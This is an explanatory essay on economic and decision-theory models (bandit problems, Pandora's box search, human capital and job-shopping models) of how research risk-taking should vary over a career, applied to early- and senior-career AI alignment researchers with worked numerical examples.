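# When in a scientific career to take research risks: life-cycle models and their application to AI alignment

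## What the models compare

Economists and decision theorists have built models of how a scientist's best choice of project changes over a career, including how much risk to take. For example, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, might have two years to spend on one of two projects. She could test a known technique on newer systems, which will almost certainly produce a useful but modest paper. Or she could try to develop a new theory of how such systems come to have goals, which will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. The question is whether her choice should depend on her career stage.

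A safe project has a predictable, modest result. A risky project, or long shot, will probably fail but would be worth much more than a safe project if it succeeded. Early-career researchers have little track record and many working years left, while senior researchers have an established record and fewer years left. If a safe project is worth 1, and a long shot has a 10 percent chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise worth nothing, the long shot is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on average, which is less than the safe project. Considered alone, the long shot is therefore a bad choice at any career stage. The arguments about career stage concern factors that this calculation leaves out.

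### Kinds of research risk

*Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) distinguishes several ways a project can go wrong, using the example of IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole. Four broader categories are enough here: technical, execution, competition and career risk.

Technical risk is the chance that the method is unsound or that the phenomenon doesn't exist. Franzoni and Stephan estimate the probability of success on each count and multiply the two. If a method has a 50 percent chance of working and the phenomenon has a 20 percent chance of existing, the project has a 10 percent chance of success. The IceCube team expected to find clear ice at a depth of around 500 meters, but it was 1,000 meters deeper. Execution risk is the chance that a team lacks the skill, equipment or time it needs. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, the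 available techniques were good enough to guarantee eventual success, but nobody knew whether fifteen years would be enough. A working draft took less than ten years. Competition risk is the chance that another team publishes first, since a second report of a finding is worth less than the first.

Career risk is the risk to the researcher's job, reputation and next grant. A failed project usually leaves science where it was, so the worst outcome for science is about zero, but the researcher who ran the project can end up worse off. Francis Halzen, who proposed IceCube, first presented the idea at a small conference in Poland partly to protect his reputation. Franzoni and Stephan leave the researcher's own stakes out of the framework in the 2022 revision of their paper on peer review of grant proposals. A funder can reasonably leave them out, but anyone trying to predict what researchers will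 choose has to include them.

Projects that fail at their main goal also usually produce something useful. The IceCube team put its early instrument in ice that was too shallow, then realized that it had the most sensitive supernova detector on the planet. Franzoni and Stephan therefore calculate a project's expected value as the value of the main result times its probability, plus the value of any secondary result times its probability. If the long shot above has a 60 percent chance of a by-product worth 0.5, its expected value rises from 0.8 to 1.1, enough to beat the safe project. Fields differ a lot in what a failed project leaves behind. A biologist told Franzoni and Stephan that in protein structure determination there is nothing to publish along the way and nothing to fall back on.

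Contrary to common assumptions, some research is safe, and staying with an old topic can be riskier than starting a new one. Somebody who starts a Cochrane review, which pools the existing studies of a medical treatment, knows that she can finish and publish it. James Allison kept working on a molecule that restrains the immune system when clinicians doubted cancer immunotherapy and drug companies had no interest in it. The resulting drug was approved in 2011 and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018, but persisting had been the riskier choice. Data on how often scientists switch topics are therefore a poor guide to how much risk they take.

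The probabilities themselves may be unreliable. Franzoni and Stephan compare two proposals, each with a 20 percent chance of success. One uses a known method that has worked in about a fifth of past cases, while the other's 20 percent is a reviewer's guess. Their expected values are identical, although the reviewer knows far more about the first. Stirling (2023) criticized precision in a published reply, *Against misleading technocratic precision in research evaluation and wider policy*. A new theory of alignment seems closer to the guessed case, so the 10 percent used here is useful mainly for comparing researchers who face the same long shot.

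### Time, options and costs

Discounting means valuing a later result less than an equal result now. At 4 percent a year, a result worth 100 that arrives in ten years counts as about 68 today.

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The event could be retirement or the deadline. The deadline is the date after which human alignment research can no longer change the outcome, either because AI systems have taken over the work or because the outcome is already fixed. At a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, a researcher has a 59 percent chance of still being at work after five years. Hazard and discounting compound, so with both, the result worth 100 in ten years counts as about 24.

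The career horizon is the number of working years a researcher has left. A technique that takes two years to learn and then adds one unit a year to her output is worth 28 units if she has thirty years left and 3 if she has five, before discounting.

Option value is the extra value of trying something because one can continue if it goes well and stop if it does not. Suppose the long shot has a 0.1 chance of opening a whole direction, and a good direction yields 8 in every two-year period. Over six years, a researcher who must stay with the long shot expects 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, against 3 from safe work. If she can return to safe work after a failed first period, she expects 2.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.2. The difference of 1.8 is the option value, and it makes the long shot better than safe work. This calculation assumes that two years are enough to tell whether the direction is good, which is optimistic.

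Trying a risky direction beats safe work only if the probability that the direction is good exceeds a threshold, called the break-even belief. For a single long shot worth 8, the threshold is 12.5 percent. In the six-year example, where the researcher is free to stop, it is about 4.5 percent.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best work given up in order to do something else. If two years of safe work would have produced results worth 3 units for a senior researcher and 1 unit for a newcomer, the senior researcher gives up three times as much to take the same long shot. Franzoni and Stephan compare this cost to the price of a lottery ticket, because the researcher bears it whether the project succeeds or fails, separately from any loss that failure brings.

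A researcher has a comparative advantage in one kind of work if the ratio of their skill at it to their skill at another kind is higher than someone else's, even if they are worse at both. Suppose a senior researcher is twice as good as a newcomer at long shots and three times as good at safe work. Although the senior researcher is better at both, the newcomer has the comparative advantage in long shots, because the senior researcher's lead is smaller there.

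### Research as an investment

The older life-cycle models do not include a choice between safe and risky projects. They come from human capital theory, in which people invest in their skills much as a firm invests in machines. Folland's essay *The Academic Researcher and Father Time* explains the reasoning. Researchers work because they enjoy it and because it brings money and status. They have to keep learning to stay productive, since their knowledge goes out of date. Learning takes time now and brings benefits over the following years, so researchers invest less in it when few years remain before retirement. Their knowledge then declines, and so does their output. Because a career starts with intensive learning in graduate school, output first rises and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U.

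How much the horizon matters depends on how long knowledge lasts. Suppose a piece of knowledge yields 1 a year at first and loses its worth at a rate δ, while the researcher discounts the future at a rate r. With T years left, it is worth

(1 − e^(−(r + δ)T)) / (r + δ).

If r is 4 percent and δ is 20 percent, the knowledge is worth 4.2 to someone with thirty years left, 3.8 with ten and 2.1 with three. A researcher ten years from retirement therefore has almost as much reason to learn as a newcomer, and the incentive falls sharply only near the end of a career. If knowledge never decays, the figures are 17.5, 8.2 and 2.8, and the number of years left matters throughout a career. A long career ahead is therefore a much weaker reason to learn in a field where techniques become outdated within a few years.

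Levin and Stephan (1991), in *Research Productivity over the Life Cycle*, tested the investment account by linking a survey that followed the same PhD scientists over time to their publication records. The study covered six fields in physics and the earth sciences, according to *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023). In five of the six, publishing rose and then fell over the life cycle. The exception was particle physics, where scientists often speak of being on a "religious quest" and where Levin and Stephan saw no sign that investment motives drive output. That fits the theory fairly well, since people who would do the work for its own sake don't need future returns to motivate them. Levin and Stephan also found no general support for the idea that the most recently trained scientists are the most productive, which one might expect if knowledge improves from one generation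 to the next.

These results are about the number of papers scientists publish, which cannot show how risky their projects were. Output would fall late in a career if senior scientists stopped investing, but also if they moved to riskier projects that mostly failed.

The effect of aging is also hard to isolate statistically, because a scientist's age is always the calendar year minus her year of birth. Hall, Mairesse and Turner (2005), in *Identifying Age, Cohort and Period Effects in Scientific Research Productivity*, show that no data can separate the effects of aging, generation and calendar time without an added assumption, and that a careless assumption can produce a misleading age curve. Following the same people over time removes the differences between them, but it doesn't separate aging from changes in science during those years. The hump may not be stable, either. Stroebe (2014),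 in *The Graying of Academia*, reviews four decades of research and reports that early studies typically found a decline after the age of 40 to 45, while more recent ones do not. Yet Yu and colleagues, using 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009, still find a hump in the number of papers, with the peak at 21 to 25 years of experience.

Stephan herself later judged the human capital model "not up to the task" of explaining scientists' careers, because discovery depends so much on resources (*The Economics of Science*, 1996).

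Feichtinger, Grass and Kort (2019), in *Optimal scientific production over the life cycle*, try to repair the model by adding reputation. They use optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Their scientist has a stock of knowledge K and a stock of reputation R, and in the base case she publishes at the rate

P = K^0.8 × (R + 1)^0.5.

Reputation thus multiplies the papers that knowledge produces, so a scientist with no knowledge produces none. Knowledge decays at 20 percent a year and reputation at 10 percent. The scientist continuously decides how much to study and how much to network. Both are more productive the more she already knows, and both become unpleasant in excess. She maximizes her papers minus the unpleasantness of effort, discounted at 4 percent a year over a fifty-year career, plus any value she places on her final knowledge and reputation.

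If a scientist places no value on her final standing, her output tapers off before retirement, as in the older models. If she values it enough, her output can rise until she retires, or dip in mid-career and recover. So a short horizon alone doesn't force a decline. A small difference in starting knowledge can also matter. In one set-up, a scientist who begins just above a threshold has a career that rises and then falls, while the career of one who begins just below it declines from the start.

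In a version where the scientist cares a great deal about her final reputation, a longer career delays that reward, so she needs more knowledge at the outset for a productive career to be worth building. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that a later retirement age could therefore discourage research. Whether more years ahead give more reason to invest, as is usually presumed, depends on when the payoff comes.

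These results are theoretical. Feichtinger and colleagues chose parameter values that reproduce four career patterns already known from North American computer science departments. This shows only that such motives could produce the patterns. The model also includes no randomness. An hour of study adds a known amount of knowledge, so the scientist never faces a project that might fail.

### Where the disagreement lies

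A long shot is partly an investment. If it succeeds, the researcher has a direction to work in for years, and she can use it for longer if she starts earlier in her career. Opportunity cost usually favors starting early too, because the safe work an early-career researcher gives up is less valuable. The two arguments can differ on how much career stage matters, but in an ordinary career both favor taking long shots near the beginning.

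The main arguments for taking risks later in a career concern job security and skill, which are separate from the number of years left. Franzoni and Stephan observe that a disappointing result does less damage to a scholar with tenure than to one still working towards it. Junior scholars may also keep to safe work because they want to look able to future employers and funders, an effect known as career concerns. But Franzoni and Stephan add that a junior scholar gains more from a major success, so lacking tenure can also be a reason to take risks. Senior researchers may also be better at telling a promising long shot from a hopeless one.

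Career stage differs from age, and the gap is growing in some fields. Jones (2010) finds in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* that as knowledge accumulates, scientists train for longer and make their key contributions later in life. Yu and colleagues note that the average age at a first independent grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 37 in 1980 to 42 in 2007. A scientist can also become a newcomer again late in a career, with a senior researcher's short horizon but a junior researcher's weak position. Franzoni and Stephan quote an eminent scientist who, at 55, left a field he led for one where nobody knew him. He struggled for years to find funding and collaborators.

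Alignment can produce the opposite combination because the field is young. Someone with five or six years of work in it may already lead a team, with perhaps thirty working years ahead of her. Her time is valuable and her record can survive a failure, but her career horizon is close to a newcomer's. The two arguments for early risk-taking therefore conflict in her case, because her long horizon favors a risky project but the value of the work she would give up counts against it.

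## The case for early-career researchers: more years to use what a risky project teaches

### A known option and an unknown one

The argument for taking risks early starts from a decision problem that statisticians call the one-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A person chooses repeatedly between an option whose value she knows and one whose value she doesn't. Each time she tries the unknown option, she gives up the known reward but gains information she can use on every later turn, so the same information is worth more to someone with more turns left.

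Suppose that safe work yields 1 a year, a good risky direction yields 5 a year and a bad one yields nothing, and that one year of work is enough to tell which kind it is. A researcher with T years left who never tries the direction gets T. If she tries it and it is good, she gets 5T. If it is bad, she loses one year and gets T − 1. Trying the direction therefore beats safe work if the probability that it is good is above

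1 / (4T + 1).

With one year left, this break-even belief is 20 percent, because she has no time to use what she learns and only the average payoff counts. It falls to 7.7 percent with three years left, 2.4 percent with ten, and 0.8 percent with thirty.

Delaying the attempt also reduces what a researcher can expect to gain, because a good direction yields benefits every year she uses it. If the direction has a 10 percent chance of being good, each year of safe work before trying it lowers her expected total by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. With thirty years left, her expected total is 41.1 if she tries it at once and 37.1 if she first does ten years of safe work.

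### The break-even belief

Few research directions show their worth within a year. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a version of the problem in which even a good option can go years without a success. One of its examples is an oil company dividing its effort between an established field and a new site that may have no oil.

In their model, the safe option yields s a year. A bad risky option yields nothing. A good one produces successes at random times, on average λ a year, with a total value averaging g a year. Since only a good option can succeed, the first success proves that the option is good. Until then, the researcher gradually becomes more pessimistic about it. She discounts the future at a rate r, here the ordinary discount rate plus the hazard rate of retirement.

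To find the break-even belief, consider a researcher who is about to give up. She can turn to safe work now, or she can spend one more short stretch on the risky direction and turn to safe work if nothing happens. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, use the same comparison in a version where time moves in steps. If p is the probability that the direction is good, the extra stretch costs her s − pg per unit of time, which is the safe result minus the average risky one. It brings a first success at the rate pλ. A success raises her yearly result from s to g for the rest of her career, which is worth (g − s)/r. At the break-even belief, the cost equals the expected gain:

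s − pg = pλ(g − s)/r.

Solving for p gives

p* = rs / (rg + λ(g − s)).

Keller and colleagues state their result for any number of people, in terms of the ratio r/λ. For one person, it reduces to this formula.

Now let s = 1, g = 5 and λ = 0.2. A good direction then produces a success every five years on average, and each success is worth 25 years of safe work. Let r be 0.05 for an early-career researcher and 0.15 for a senior one. With a discount rate of 2 percent, these values correspond to average remaining careers of about 33 and 8 years. The break-even belief is about 4.8 percent for the early-career researcher and 9.7 percent for the senior one. For someone who ignores the future, it is s/g, or 20 percent. These figures assume that both researchers' safe work is worth the same, so their break-even beliefs differ only because of their horizons.

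Career stage changes the decision only if the probability that the risky direction is good lies between the two researchers' thresholds. Both should try a direction with a 15 percent chance of being good, and neither should try one with a 3 percent chance. At 10 percent, trying it gains the early-career researcher about 9 percent compared with a career of safe work, and gains the senior researcher practically nothing. At 20 percent, the gains are 43 and 24 percent. These gains come entirely from the option to leave the risky direction, because at 20 percent a researcher who had to stay with it forever would do exactly as well as with safe work.

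A longer horizon also justifies persisting for longer. If both researchers start out believing a direction has a 20 percent chance of being good and see no success, the senior researcher should stop after about 4.2 years and the early-career researcher after 8.0, although few early-career posts last that long. Keller and colleagues point out that even the best plan sometimes leads a researcher to abandon a good direction, though this happens less often to patient people. With these numbers, the early-career researcher gives up on 20 percent of good directions before they produce anything, and the senior researcher gives up on 43 percent.

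A constant hazard rate is a simplification, because it implies that a researcher's expected time to retirement never gets shorter. If she instead knows her retirement date and discounts at 2 percent, the same reasoning gives a break-even belief of 4.3 percent with thirty years left, 8.2 percent with ten and 13.6 percent with three. Differences in remaining time therefore matter most near retirement, as they did for investment in knowledge that lasts only a few years.

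Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, prove a more general result about patience. They measure what a person gives up to experiment at each step as the best reward she could expect at that moment minus the reward she expects from what she actually does. Under an optimal plan, the expected total she gives up is at most the expected gap between the best and worst possible rewards, multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the present value of a reward of 1 received one step later. With yearly steps, the multiplier is 20 at a discount rate of 5 percent and 6.7 at 15 percent. The limit holds whatever she believes at the start and however she gets her information, so it doesn't depend on the special features of Keller and colleagues' model. Because it is only an upper limit, it leaves room for a newcomer to give up more in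 order to learn, but she may have nothing to learn that would justify doing so.

For given values of s and g, the break-even belief depends only on the ratio of r to λ, so how fast a direction produces results matters as much as how long the researcher has left. If a good direction succeeds once a year on average, the break-even belief falls to 1.2 percent for the early-career researcher and 3.2 percent for the senior one. If it succeeds once in twenty years, the figures rise to 11.1 and 15.8 percent. The gap is widest, at a little over 5 percentage points, when the average wait is about nine years. It narrows when results come much faster, because even a senior researcher has time to use them, and when they come much more slowly, because even an early-career researcher may never see them.

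A researcher can also learn from other people's attempts. When several people can try the same kind of risky option and see each other's results, Keller and colleagues find that each has a reason to leave the experimenting to the others. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the group experiments only as much as one person would alone. A newcomer may then do better to continue with safe work while others try the risky option. Renault and colleagues find a different result when two people see each other's choices but not the outcomes. A person who continues may have succeeded, so her persistence encourages the other to continue. If neither randomizes, they experiment at least as much as would be best for the pair and at most twice as much. The second case probably fits better in fields where researchers rarely publish failures.

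### Which project to try first

The bandit argument shows when an unknown option is worth trying, but a researcher often has several unknown projects and must decide what order to try them in. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem. A searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. She opens them one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

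Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. This is the size of a sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward to fall back on. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has found a reward higher than the reservation prices of all the boxes that remain. If a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is

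z = (pR − c) / p,

provided that opening it is worthwhile on average and there is no discounting. Between two boxes with the same expected net gain, Pandora should therefore start with the one that is less likely to succeed. A box's worst outcomes have no effect on its place in the order, because after a bad outcome she simply moves on to the next box. Its best outcomes matter a great deal, because they let her stop. Weitzman concludes that unlikely but very valuable options are "prime candidates for early investigation".

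Suppose opening either of two boxes costs 0.2. One holds 10 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty, and the other holds a sure 2. Their reservation prices are 8 and 1.8, so Pandora should open the risky box first. If she then opens the safe box only when the risky one is empty, she expects −0.2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.42, compared with 1.8 from the safe box alone. If she has time to open only one box, she should choose the safe one, because the risky box alone yields 0.8 on average.

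Most of the gain in this example comes from having time for both boxes. If Pandora opens the safe box first and then the risky one, she expects 2.40, only 0.02 less than if she starts with the risky one. Starting with the risky box is slightly better because it gives her a 10 percent chance of an early success, which would save her the cost of opening the safe box. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains the order in terms of information. Pandora can use what she finds in the risky box to decide whether to open the safe one, but she would open the risky box whatever she found in the safe one.

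Weitzman's example compares two new production technologies at an interest rate of 10 percent per period. The first costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and an 80 percent chance of saving nothing. Developed alone, the first is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. But a firm that can develop one after the other should start with the second, riskier technology. This order is worth 56.3, less than 1 percent more than the 55.9 from the reverse order.

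Pandora collects a single reward at the end, whereas a researcher collects results throughout her career. An early success is worth more to the researcher because she can build on it for longer, which is why she lost 4 units by delaying ten years in the bandit example. But a safe project can also produce results while she looks for something better. Weitzman notes that in extreme cases this could make it best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that has modest benefits. He also expects a binding time limit to favor less risky options, and suggests that a high discount rate can approximate such a limit. The formula for the break-even belief includes retirement in r for the same reason.

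In Weitzman's model, Pandora has to open even the safe box before she can take what is in it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets her take an unopened box when she stops searching, and finds that this can change the best order for opening the boxes. In the two-box example, the safe box holds a sure 2, so she learns nothing by opening it. If she can take it unopened, trying the risky box first is worth −0.2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. A safe research project is different because the researcher still has to do the work, even if she knows the result in advance.

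### Trying risky occupations when young

Labor economists have applied similar reasoning to whole occupations. Heckman's *Notes on “A Theory of Job Shopping”* (2023) sets out a model that Johnson published in 1978. A worker chooses between two occupations with the same average earnings. Her earnings in each depend on her general ability, which one occupation may reward more than the other, and on how well that occupation suits her. She knows neither in advance. She works in one occupation for a period, sees what she earns, and then stays or moves at no cost.

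In this model, a worker should start in the occupation where earnings vary more. She can stay if she does well and leave if she does badly, so a very bad result lowers her earnings for only one period. When earnings follow a normal distribution and her results in one occupation don't help predict her results in the other, this choice adds about 0.4 standard deviations to her expected earnings in the second period. The gain is therefore about 1.2 if she starts in an occupation with a standard deviation of 3, compared with 0.4 if the standard deviation is 1. In a longer career, she gets at least this gain in every later period, so a worker with thirty periods ahead has much more reason to start in the riskier occupation than one with three.

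Heckman stresses that the variation must be in true income and not in its measurement. This matters for research because one good or bad result can be largely luck. If luck adds as much variance to the first result as the true differences do, the gain of 1.2 falls to about 0.85. The first project still helps the researcher choose a line of work, but it is weaker evidence of how well she would do in it over a career.

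Miller's *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984) treats each occupation as a bandit that a worker can return to over many periods. As Heckman notes, Miller leaves out general ability and concentrates on what a worker learns about her fit with each occupation. The worker follows a rule that Gittins and Jones developed in the 1970s, always choosing the option with the highest index. An option's index is the sure payment per period that would be just as attractive as the right to try the option and stop at any time. An occupation she knows little about can have a high index even if its average payoff is low, because the index includes the option value of finding a good match.

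If the risky research direction above has a 10 percent chance of being good, it yields only 0.5 a year on average to someone who never abandons it. With λ = 0.2, its index is 1.79 for the early-career researcher and 1.03 for the senior one. The option to try it is therefore worth as much to the early-career researcher as safe work that yields 79 percent more than her current safe work.

Data on careers in general fit the idea that young workers search for good matches. Topel and Ward (1992), in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, find that a typical young man in the United States works for seven employers in his first ten years, about two-thirds of all the jobs he will hold. Wage gains from changing jobs account for at least a third of his wage growth in this period. But frequent job changes don't show that workers chose risky jobs, because people who started in safe jobs and kept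 finding better ones would also move often. The figures are therefore better evidence that early learning is valuable than that it should begin with risk.

Johnson (1980), in *Job Shopping Among Young Men*, finds that job changes in the first five years of a career improve the match between workers and jobs. Changes in the second five years lower wages and make them more unequal, and he concludes that they do not appear to be efficient. The later changes may not cause the lower wages, since people still changing jobs after five years may just have had bad luck. If the finding carries over to research, the best time to explore would be the first few years, and a researcher with twenty-five years left might already have had most of the benefit of exploring.

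### When failure is hard to see or stopping is costly

These models all depend on the researcher's ability to tell when a direction has failed. In Keller and colleagues' model, she infers failure from the absence of success. If she starts out thinking a direction has a 20 percent chance of being good, her estimate falls to 14 percent after two years without a success and to 8 percent after five. The model assumes that a bad direction never produces a success, but in real research, a mistaken theory of how AI systems come to have goals could lead to interesting papers for years before anyone showed that it was mistaken.

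Later models allow for this kind of ambiguity. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, combine a steady flow of noisy results with sudden good or bad news, and allow more than two possible values for the risky option. Their players also receive free background information, which ensures they eventually learn the truth. Their example is a research team reading patents and journal articles. A new research direction that few others work on offers much less of this information, so the assumption fits the most unusual long shots least well.

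Researchers' accounts suggest that feedback is slow. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, observes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether she chooses problems well. L Rudolf L interviewed successful researchers for *A model of research skill* and got the impression that research gives worse feedback than programming or startups. These are only impressions, but they suggest low values of λ, at which early-career researchers also need a fairly high chance of success.

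The option to stop is also worth less if leaving a direction sets a researcher back. In *My research process*, Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, advises researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but warns that those who switch constantly without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. For the simple example in which one year of work reveals whether a direction is good, the table gives the break-even belief when stopping has no penalty, when the researcher loses another year getting back to safe work, and when the safe work she returns to is permanently worth a fifth less.

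| Years left | Stopping is free | Returning costs a year | Safe work is worth a fifth less afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 5.4% |

Losing a year roughly doubles the break-even belief, but a researcher with thirty years left still needs only a very small chance of success. The permanent loss weakens the argument much more, because she bears it every year and the total grows with the length of her career. With this loss, the break-even belief never falls below 4.8 percent, however many years she has left. In the extreme case where failure ends her career, the break-even belief is 20 percent regardless of how many years remain.

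A researcher who leaves safe work for a risky project could well be unable to return. After a few years away from testing known alignment techniques, she may find that other teams have done the obvious tests, or that employers now prefer people who never left. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, Pandora can always go back to the best reward she has found. The argument for exploring early is therefore strongest for a researcher whose skills in safe work stay in demand, which depends on her field as well as her career stage.

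### Whether newcomers can read the results

The same calculation applies to a researcher who misreads her results. Suppose that after a year on a bad direction she has a one-in-five chance of mistaking it for a good one and staying with it until she retires. The last column of the table gives her break-even beliefs in this case. A long career makes the mistake worse, since she has more years to spend on the wrong direction. This is an extreme case, because few people would persist for thirty years, but a newcomer with no experienced colleague to correct her could lose a good part of a decade.

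Inexperience can also make successes slower to arrive. The break-even belief depends on r/λ, so a newcomer whose successes come at a third of a senior researcher's rate has the same threshold as a senior researcher with three times her r, assuming a good direction is worth as much to her each year. In the numerical example, this cancels the whole advantage of her longer career. But Keller and colleagues define g as the rate of successes times their average size, so someone with fewer successes would usually also get less from a good direction, and her threshold would be higher still. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, study two people who explore the risky option with different technologies. They find there is always an equilibrium in which the person with the inferior technology follows a cut-off rule, trying the option only while her belief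 is above a certain level.

A third problem is that newcomers may start with the wrong beliefs. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), a guide to research on what happens inside AI models, Nanda writes that novices often become convinced of a direction well before they develop the ability to doubt bad ideas. Suppose an early-career researcher puts the chance that a direction is good at 10 percent when the evidence supports only 2 percent. With the baseline numbers, she will spend four years on a direction she should not have started. The formula gives the lowest probability she can accept, but she still has to estimate the actual probability, and newcomers have had the least chance to practice that kind of judgment.

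### Short projects first

Nanda recommends that beginners start with projects that give quick feedback. He suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After each project, they should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what to do differently. They should then move gradually to sprints of one or two weeks and continue the projects that go well.

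Nanda tells beginners not to worry at first about research taste, which includes judging which problems are promising. He reasons that people learn a skill faster when they find out sooner whether they have used it well. Running an experiment and interpreting the result can give feedback within hours, but taste takes much longer to learn. He tells beginners to get around their lack of taste, for example by taking a problem from a mentor or making a small extension to a published paper. In practice, this means starting with fairly safe projects.

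Weitzman's work on search supports part of this advice. His rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. When the rewards are related, he thinks it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should favor a box that tells her more about the rest. A five-day project has little value in itself but can teach a beginner how to judge many later projects, including risky ones.

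Following Nanda's advice also takes up little of the time that makes early exploration attractive. In the simple bandit example, waiting a year to try a direction with a 10 percent chance of being good is equivalent to losing 0.4 years of safe work, and the exercises he describes before the longer sprints take about two months. If practice raised a newcomer's λ from 0.1 to 0.2, her break-even belief would fall from 7.7 to 4.8 percent. A researcher with thirty years ahead could therefore follow the advice and still take her first long shot near the beginning of her career. The advice weighs much more heavily against starting a PhD with a five-year gamble than against taking such a gamble a year or two later.

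These skills may not carry over to every kind of alignment research. Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, partly because feedback comes quickly. A researcher developing a theory of how future systems will form goals may have no quick experiment to run, and practice on small experiments may not teach her which theories deserve years of work. Nanda also thinks it is often good for a beginner to pursue an idea with great conviction once or twice and find out that it was wrong.

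His case for quick feedback also applies to experienced researchers. In a talk about his team's work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says that most research directions are not fruitful and that researchers need something to help them fail fast. A newcomer and a senior researcher both gain when a long shot can begin with a short test of its weakest assumption. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 reduces the gap between their break-even beliefs from about 5 percentage points to 2. The horizon matters more for long shots that offer no such test, but a beginner is also most likely to misjudge her progress on those projects.

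## The case for early-career researchers: a senior researcher's time costs more

The comparison of break-even beliefs above assumes that all researchers' safe work is equally valuable. In practice, a senior researcher usually gives up more than a newcomer by taking a long shot, because she could otherwise have produced more safe results and given more help to less experienced colleagues. According to the opportunity-cost argument, newcomers should take the long shots because less is lost when they fail.

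When a risky project fails, a senior researcher loses time in which she could have done more safe work than a newcomer. But she may also achieve more than a newcomer when a risky project succeeds. The argument for leaving risks to early-career researchers therefore works only if seniority improves safe work more than it improves risky work.

### Productivity and comparative advantage

Let k be the ratio g/s, which is the value of a year on a good risky direction relative to a year of safe work. Dividing the top and bottom of the break-even formula by s gives

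p* = r / (rk + λ(k − 1)).

The values of s and g now matter only through their ratio, k = g/s. With s = 1 and g = 5, the senior researcher's break-even belief is 9.7 percent. If seniority triples the value of both kinds of work, s is 3 and g is 15, but k is still 5, so her break-even belief does not change.

Higher productivity does increase the loss from a bad bet, but it also increases the loss from passing up a good one. Suppose a newcomer's safe work is worth 1, and a long shot is worth eight times as much as safe work if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. At a 10 percent chance of success, a newcomer who tries the long shot loses 0.2 on average, and a senior researcher who is three times as productive loses 0.6. At a 20 percent chance, the newcomer gains 0.6 and the senior researcher gains 1.8.

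If seniority triples s but only doubles g, so that s is 3 and g is 10, the senior researcher has a comparative advantage in safe work, and her break-even belief rises to about 15.5 percent. She should then turn down a direction with a 12 percent chance of being good, though she should try it if seniority had tripled both s and g. If experience instead helps most with long shots, k rises and her break-even belief falls. Because her horizon is shorter, she would need a k of about 9.6, nearly twice the newcomer's, to match the newcomer's break-even belief of 4.8 percent.

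The two arguments for early risk-taking conflict for an alignment researcher who already leads a team but has about thirty working years left. Her long horizon favors taking risks, while the high value of her time favors safe work. If her safe work is worth 3, a good risky direction is worth 10, and her r is 0.05, her break-even belief is 7.9 percent. That is higher than the newcomer's 4.8 percent but about half the figure for an equally productive researcher near the end of a career, so with these numbers her long horizon matters more than the value of her time.

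### Supervision and research time

A senior researcher who takes on a long shot may give up some of other people's output as well as her own. Suppose she supervises four newcomers and raises the yearly output of each by a quarter of a unit. Her supervision then adds 1 unit a year, as much as her own safe work if s is 1. How much this raises her break-even belief depends on whether she can keep supervising while she works on the long shot. The table uses g = 5 and λ = 0.2, as before.

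| Her supervision | Break-even belief with about 33 years left | Break-even belief with about 8 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Continues throughout | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| Stops until her first success | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Stops for as long as she stays with the risky direction | 11.8% | 22.2% |

If the senior researcher keeps supervising, the newcomers gain the same amount whichever project she chooses, so supervision doesn't affect the comparison. If she stops supervising until her first success and then brings the newcomers into the new direction, her break-even belief doubles.

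These figures assume that nobody takes her place. If another supervisor would do 80 percent as well, only the remaining fifth is lost, and the 19.4 percent in the table falls to 11.6 percent. Mentoring is therefore a strong reason for senior researchers to avoid long shots when supervisors are scarce, but a weaker one otherwise. Supervisors may well be scarce in alignment, because the field is young and few people have long experience in it.

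A mentor can also make newcomers' long shots less risky by noticing when they have mistaken a bad direction for a good one. In a few hours a month, a senior researcher can contribute her judgment to long shots without giving up her own safe work.

Salaries are an obvious but poor measure of what senior time is worth. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, surveyed 4,357 research-active professors at about 150 US institutions. Full professors earned about $201,000 a year on average, 1.6 times the $126,000 that assistant professors earned. But grants, publications and citations explain only about 3 percent of the differences in earnings beyond what field, institution, rank, tasks and sources of income already explain. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much more research a full professor would give up than an assistant professor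 by spending the same time on a risky project.

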